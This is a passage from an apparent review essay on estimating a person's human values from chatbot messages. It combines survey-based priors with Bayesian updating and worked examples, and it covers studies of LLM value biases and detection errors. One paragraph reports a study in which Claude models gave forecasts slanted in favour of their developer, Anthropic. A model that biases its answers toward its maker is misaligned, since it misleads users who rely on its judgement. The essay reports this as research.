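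Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. All three favoured benevolence and universalism. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two did, which Segerer links to collectivist culture. The estimate is very imprecise, and DeepSeek's explanations disclaim personal ambition because it is an AI, which suggests another reason for the lower ratings. A model that avoids claiming ambitions for itself may have no trouble recognising them in a person.

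These leanings can start early in a model's development. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers use to score candidate answers when training a chatbot. Reward models built on different base models had different value biases even when trained on identical data. However, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values a model expresses vary between uses.

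Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences can affect its judgement of other matters. In *Value Leakage* (2026), users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than when it was in OpenAI. These forecasts were biased, but they don't show that models misread other people's values.

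If models tend to detect the values they favour, they should report benevolence, security and self-direction too often, and tradition, power and achievement too rarely. The results of the Russian test partly fit this pattern. The models recognised benevolence in 82% of the texts where it was the main value, but tradition in only 60%. When they answered "tradition", they were right 91% of the time, so they used the label too sparingly. The underestimate of tradition in Yun and colleagues' chatbot study also fits, although those chats seldom touched on customs.

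Other results from the same test do not fit this explanation. The models recognised universalism in 47.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any value, even though Segerer's models rated it highly. Power and achievement together made up 19.8% of the models' answers, almost exactly their true share of 20%, although models tend to rate both low. The errors also varied greatly between models. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model, from Google's Gemma family, rarely made such mistakes. The leanings in *Value Portrait* were broadly similar across models, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of errors that differ this much.

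None of these studies measured both a model's leanings and its reading errors. An experiment could change the leanings and check whether the labels change too. *Value Portrait* provides a possible method, since instructing GPT-4o to favour universalism or power strongly raised its own scores for those values. If GPT-4o labelled more universalism in the same texts after being instructed to favour it, its leanings would be distorting its reading.

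The evidence is clearer that models misrepresent how values differ between groups. *Value Portrait* had GPT-4o answer as people from different groups and compared the results with survey data from 37,498 Europeans. GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, but in the survey women scored 0.11 points higher than men. It also scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism when answering as someone on the left than as someone on the right, while the difference in the survey was 0.03. Part of this mismatch may arise because left and right mean different things in Europe and the United States.

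Howard and colleagues came closer to testing how models judge an individual. They showed models images of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings, asked about the person's values, and compared the answers with international surveys. Several models reversed the real relationship between socioeconomic status and respect for authority, and some errors appeared only for people depicted as Middle Eastern. Researchers could apply this method to text by keeping a message the same, changing only the writer's name or country, and checking whether the estimated values change.

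### Reddit forums compared with surveys

In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared values detected in Reddit forums for particular places with surveys of those places. They trained an encoder on ValueNet and the mostly American arguments from 2022, then applied it to posts and comments from 11,616 forums.

One study measured how strongly posts in the forums of US states related to tradition. The scores correlated at 0.55 with surveyed conservatism and at 0.63 with surveyed religiosity, but they don't show whether the writers approve of tradition. Posts in the forums on religion and atheism both referred to tradition often, and both were negative about it. The state results may be partly because people in religious states, including those who dislike religion, have more reason to discuss it.

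The values expressed on Reddit in different countries largely failed to match survey results. Borenstein and colleagues collected up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments from each of 32 countries, machine-translated them into English, and compared all ten values with the questionnaire results of Schwartz and Cieciuch. The average rank correlation was −0.03. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because Reddit users differ from survey respondents and because people online tend to react to events and to each other. They also cite a study of tweets from known locations that found no correlation with surveys.

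Reddit users presumably differ from survey respondents in American states too, but if they differ in a similar way in every state, the states can still be ranked correctly. The difference may vary between countries, because Reddit may attract a broad public in one country and a small, educated, English-speaking group in another.

The international comparison was also harder because it involved translation, a detector trained mainly on American arguments, and all ten values, whereas the state comparison used one value that has characteristic words. The state surveys measured ideology and religiosity rather than values. The gap between about 0.6 and −0.03 therefore can't be attributed to culture alone.

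### National habits in answering surveys

Questionnaire scores can also be biased. Centring corrects for people who rate everything high, but not for people who use a narrow range of the scale. Suppose people in two countries care equally little about tradition, with a true centred score of −1.0. If people in one country avoid the ends of the scale and use only half the range, their score becomes −0.5, and they appear to value tradition more than people in the other country.

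Researchers could divide each person's scores by how widely that person's ratings vary. This would correct for some people using a narrower range of ratings, but would also erase real differences in how strongly people prefer some values over others. It also wouldn't help if a custom affects how people report only one value. Where modesty is expected, for example, people may understate their interest in achievement.

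Language models also differ in how they use the rating scale. In Segerer's results, ChatGPT gave higher ratings than Gemini for all four broad groups of values.

If everyone in a country shares a habit in answering questionnaires, it does little harm when researchers check text-based estimates within that country, because shifting or shrinking everyone's scores alike leaves the correlation across people unchanged. When researchers pool several countries, however, an accurate estimate can look wrong because the questionnaire score is distorted. A program can also seem more valid than it is by recognising a writer's country from place names or spelling and predicting how people there fill in surveys. Calculating validity separately for each country prevents both problems.

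## Updating a survey-based estimate of one person from a few messages

Suppose Greta, a 25-year-old in Germany, has sent a chatbot a few messages, and its developer wants to estimate how much she cares about tradition. Surveys already show roughly how much Germans her age care about it and how widely they differ. Those results give a prior, and her messages should shift the estimate only as far as they are reliable evidence of her values.

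### The estimate before any messages

The European Social Survey has interviewed random samples of people aged 15 and over every two years since 2002. Every round has included a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (European Social Survey, 2023). The best prior for Greta would be the average tradition score among German women of about her age in the latest round, together with the standard deviation of their scores. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The 2012 round had 2,958 German respondents, so a group of one sex and one decade of age would contain roughly 200, enough to estimate its average to within about 0.13 points.

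Published summaries allow a rougher calculation. GESIS, a German social-science institute, gives norms for the 2012 round. Germans' centred scores for tradition had a mean of 0.01 and a spread of 0.93. Across all 29 countries in that round, tradition correlated with age at 0.32. Greta is 1.23 standard deviations younger than the average German respondent, who was 48, so

prior mean = 0.01 − 0.32 × 1.23 × 0.93 = −0.36

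prior spread = 0.93 × √(1 − 0.32²) = 0.88

Her age lowers the estimate by more than a third of a point but narrows the spread by only 5%. About 95% of Germans her age would score between −2.08 and 1.37, so the prior says little about Greta herself. (The calculation assumes that the 29-country correlation holds in Germany, and it leaves out her sex.)

Knowing someone's country does not narrow the estimate much either. In *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe*, Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 361,269 people from 39 European countries and regions. Differences between countries made up at most 5% of the variance for five of the 21 survey items: both self-direction items, both stimulation items and the one about treating everyone equally. The share was higher for the other 16. When the share is 5%, knowing someone's country narrows the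 spread of the estimate by only 2.5%.

Random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries, which makes the share of variation between countries look too small. If only 40% of the variation within countries were real, a between-country share of 5% would rise to 12% of the real variation, and the other 88% would still be between people in the same country.

The GESIS norms are consistent with small differences between countries. The spread for tradition is 0.93 in Germany and 0.91 when all 29 countries are pooled. Large differences between countries would tend to make the pooled figure clearly bigger. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three collections of surveys, the widest covering 67 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity looked like a good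 marker of a shared national culture, so knowing a person's country probably helps more in estimating how much they value conformity than in estimating their other values.

The European Social Survey also cannot fully separate neighbouring values, because it has only two or three items per value. Dülmer and colleagues could distinguish seven values rather than ten, because conformity merged with tradition, power with achievement, and universalism with benevolence.

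Greta's own answers to an old questionnaire would make a better prior than her age and country. In a German panel in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, people's scores for conservation correlated at 0.46 between the first two waves, when they were young adults, and at 0.72 between the last two. Those correlations would narrow the spread of her likely scores by 11% and 31%. But old answers can't predict current ones exactly, because people change and their answers contain error. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people for up to 11 years. Lasting differences between people made up 45% to 59% of the variation in scores, depending on the value. Even people's exact long-run averages would therefore correlate with their scores on a single questionnaire at only about 0.67 to 0.77 (the square roots of those shares).

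### Moving the estimate

The software reads Greta's messages and rates tradition at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. To interpret that score, the developer needs to know what similar people score in similar conversations. Suppose that Germans of Greta's age average 2.6 in such conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Her score is then z = (3.2 − 2.6) / 0.4 = 1.5 standard deviations above average.

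The other ingredient is r, the validity of the text score among people who share the same prior. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the standard result is

new mean = prior mean + r × z × prior spread

new spread = prior spread × √(1 − r²)

The estimate would move the full 1.5 spreads if r were 1 and would not move if r were 0. For values in between, part of any unusual score is luck or habit, and multiplying by r removes that part on average. The second formula follows because the text explains a share r² of the remaining variation, which leaves 1 − r². Taking the square root converts this back into a spread.

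The table applies the formulas to Greta with three values of r. These values are illustrative because they come from published figures that measure different things. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 0.25 is the average weighted kappa and 0.58 is the inflated whole-profile correlation. The third value, 0.44, is the correlation that Peters and colleagues found for personality traits with directed questions.

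| r | Reduction in spread | New mean | New spread | Chance that Greta cares more about tradition than the average German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | none | −0.36 | 0.88 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 3% | −0.03 | 0.85 | 48% |
| 0.44 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.79 | 61% |
| 0.58 | 19% | 0.41 | 0.72 | 71% |

With r at 0.25, an unusually high text score moves Greta from "probably below average" to about as likely to be above average as below it, but her plausible range is almost as wide as before. If her score had been exactly what the developer expected (z = 0), the mean would have stayed at −0.36 and the spread would have shrunk by the same 3%.

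To halve the spread of an estimate of someone's PVQ-RR score, predictions from text would need to correlate with that score at r = 0.87. Random error in the questionnaire limits any such correlation to about 0.84 for a typical value, so no text could halve the uncertainty about how someone will answer.

### Ten conversations instead of one

More conversations improve the estimate, but how much depends on whether the errors in their scores are independent. If we express Greta's true departure from the prior in prior standard deviations and each text score as a z-score, each score equals r times her departure plus an error with variance 1 − r². For r = 0.25, the error variance is 0.9375, compared with 0.0625 for the part that reflects her values.

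Averaging n scores leaves the useful part unchanged and reduces the error. If the errors of any two conversations correlate at c, the variance of the average error is

(1 − r²) × (1 + (n − 1) × c) / n

and the squared correlation R² between the average score and Greta's departure is r² divided by the sum of r² and that error variance. The new spread is √(1 − R²) of the old one, as before.

| Ten conversations, each with r = 0.25 | Independent errors (c = 0) | Correlated errors (c = 0.3) |
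|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the average | 0.9375 × 1 / 10 = 0.094 | 0.9375 × 3.7 / 10 = 0.347 |
| R² | 0.0625 / 0.156 = 0.40 | 0.0625 / 0.409 = 0.15 |
| Spread, compared with the prior | √0.60 = 77% | √0.85 = 92% |
| Change in Greta's estimate if her ten scores average z = 0.5 | +0.70 | +0.27 |

With correlated errors, ten conversations carry only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would not bring the spread below 90% of the prior's spread. The last row shows the more serious problem in practice: a developer who wrongly assumes independence would move Greta's estimate more than two and a half times too far and report too narrow a range.

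Applying the single-conversation formula ten times with the same r is also wrong, even if the errors are independent. It would multiply the spread by 0.968 ten times, leaving 72% of the original spread instead of 77%. After each update less uncertainty remains, so the next score has a lower correlation with what is still unknown.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. Errors are likely to correlate, since Greta may always talk to the chatbot about work, and the same model may misread her the same way every time. To measure the correlation, researchers would need questionnaire answers from many people and several conversations from each person on different subjects.

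### How the update can go wrong

A language model may infer from Greta's slang that she is young, and from her youth that she cares little about tradition. But the prior already includes her age, so lowering the estimate again counts it twice. Suppose that, among adults of all ages, the text scores correlate at 0.30 with tradition and at 0.50 with age. Tradition itself correlates with age at 0.32. The validity that remains among people of the same age is

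(0.30 − 0.32 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.32²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.17

Using r = 0.30 would reduce the spread by 5%, when the messages justify a reduction of only 1.5%. Telling the model to ignore age may not help, since it can respond to the slang without naming her age. Measuring r within groups that share the same prior is safer.

Peters and colleagues took a step in this direction for personality. They split their participants in two by age, gender, race, education and income, and calculated correlations within each group. Only two differences between groups were significant, both involving income. They call these results preliminary, and a model could still guess from age differences within each of the two broad age groups. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants complained that the model defaulted to archetypes, which is how double counting would appear to the person being profiled.

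Another mistake is to treat a mention as approval. If Greta keeps complaining about her family's church customs, software that counts references to tradition might give her z = 1.5, while software that judges her attitude might give her −1. With r at 0.25, the first score raises her estimate by 0.33 and the second lowers it by 0.22. A count of mentions can still be useful if researchers have measured its own validity, because people like Greta, who often mention a value they reject, will already have lowered the measured r. The error is to apply an r measured for one kind of score to another. The same goes for rare values, where most of a detector's flags may be false.

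The developer should be similarly careful when a person does not mention a value. If Greta has only asked for help with a spreadsheet, she will not have mentioned tradition, but nobody else would either. Her score is therefore what the developer should expect from such a request, so z is 0. r is also close to 0, so the spread should not shrink. The right estimate is therefore the prior.

Finally, the values are linked, so news about one is news about others. If the messages bear on a second value only through the first, then

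change in second value = correlation between the values × change in first value

with each change measured in that value's own spread. In GESIS's German results, after allowance for measurement error, tradition correlates at 0.92 with conformity and at −0.36 with stimulation. With r at 0.25, Greta's messages raised tradition by 0.375 spreads. Conformity should therefore rise by about 0.35 and stimulation fall by about 0.14. These correlations come from uncentred scores, so they probably overstate how closely the relative weights move together.

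Ignoring the links between values wastes evidence and can also lead a developer to count the same evidence twice. If Greta mentions going to church with her grandmother, a detector may report tradition, conformity and benevolence. A developer who updates all three scores separately, and then lets each one raise the scores of neighbouring values, counts that remark several times.

### Asking Greta directly

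For comparison, asking someone the 21-item questionnaire's two questions about a value multiplies the spread of their true weight by √(1 − alpha), if Cronbach's alpha is a fair estimate of reliability. Under the same theory, the reliability of one question is alpha / (2 − alpha). The table shows the results using GESIS's alphas for all 29 countries.

| Value | Alpha of the two questions | Reduction in spread from one question | Reduction from both |
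|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.40 | 13% | 23% |
| Self-direction | 0.50 | 18% | 29% |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 28% | 41% |
| Achievement | 0.72 | 34% | 47% |

Even for tradition, the value this questionnaire measures worst, two questions reduce the spread of the estimate as much as ten conversations with r = 0.25 and independent errors. One question reduces it more than one conversation with r = 0.44.

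The comparison slightly understates how informative the conversations are. Their validity measures how well they predict a questionnaire score, which contains error, while the table concerns the true weight. Correcting for a typical PVQ-RR reliability of 0.70 raises the validity from 0.25 to 0.30 and the reduction from 3% to 5%. The alphas are also rough guides. A habit of rating everything highly raises them, while GESIS notes that the survey's designers chose varied items to cover each value broadly, which lowers them. A single rating cannot be centred, so a 5 from Greta could mean that she cares about tradition or that she gives most things a 5. Asking her to choose between two values would avoid this.

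Messages are still useful because they take no extra effort from the user and can add to what an answer reveals. If one question about tradition has narrowed Greta's spread to 87% of the prior, a conversation with r at 0.25 and independent errors would bring it to about 85%. But if the estimate matters for something the chatbot is about to do, asking is usually better. The best question is about a value that is still uncertain and would affect what the chatbot does. For example, asking about tradition is unlikely to help the chatbot with a spreadsheet.

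Researchers could also choose questions about value weights statistically, as Epstein and colleagues did with their calibration questions about posts.

### Combining choices with written reasons

People often reveal their values through both their choices and their writing, and the two can conflict. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) combines the two, using data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave written reasons. The researchers ranked five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

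Each person's estimate started from the same table of which values support which policies. A value counted as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy, across all participants, mentioned it. The table works like a prior because it describes which values people usually associate with a policy, before anyone looks at one person's reasons.

In one of their examples, a person gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Each value receives the points of every policy it supports, as the second column below shows. Suppose the person gives a written reason only for the third policy (leaving energy to the market), and that reason mentions only leadership. The method assumes that the higher-ranked values the person left out did not matter for that policy, and subtracts the policy's 30 points from their totals.

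| Value | Points from choices alone | Points after the written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership overtakes cooperation. Nature keeps its points because the shared table never linked it to the market policy.

The example also shows how a poor starting point can outweigh the evidence. The shared table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness always received the full 100 points. The estimate based on choices alone therefore ranked it first or joint first for every participant, however they divided their points.

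To test their methods, Liscio and colleagues had two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. The best method combined the rule above with two others that use the written reasons. Where the evaluators agreed, this combination matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone. Counting the values mentioned in the reasons, without using the choices, did almost as well.

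This is good evidence that written reasons add information beyond the choices themselves, but weaker evidence that the rankings are right. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. They also relied on the same written reasons that the methods used, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. Someone who cares about cost might not mention it because it seems too obvious, but the method treats the omission as proof that cost did not matter.

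The researchers also simulated a system that decides whom to question. It picked the people whose choices conflicted most with their reasons, and retrieved the correct labels for what they had written. This improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. One likely reason is that the people with the largest conflicts had often written very little, so the system learned little from each of them.

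### What researchers have tested on real people

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether personal evidence adds information beyond demographics. A language model read some of a person's past ratings, such as which statements they found hateful or which political opinions they held, and wrote a short description of the person's values. A second model, trained on data from other people, used the description to predict the person's remaining ratings. The researchers measured how much the description improved these predictions over knowing nothing about the person.

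In their four largest datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics usually helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive and demographics predicted better than the descriptions. Using both generally worked best, which supports starting from a demographic prior and updating it. However, the descriptions came from ratings, which are much closer to questionnaire answers than messages are, and the researchers tested them by predicting more ratings, not value weights.

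Their method would suit messages well. Researchers could train one model to predict questionnaire scores from country, age and sex, and another from the same facts plus the person's messages. The second model's improvement over the first, on people neither was trained on, would measure what the messages add to the prior without counting demographics twice.

Yun and colleagues compared estimates from messages with real users' questionnaires, but their model had no survey-based prior. A prior would have helped most with values that the chats didn't cover. The PhD student who never mentioned national security would have received an estimate close to the average for similar people, instead of a 2. Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, although most had preferred their own survey chart.

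The survey averages are measured, and the updating formulas are standard statistics. The numbers for Greta, the ten conversations and the comparison with direct questions were calculated from published or assumed figures, not measured in experiments. None of these studies started from a survey-based prior, updated it with a person's messages and checked the result against that person's questionnaire answers.
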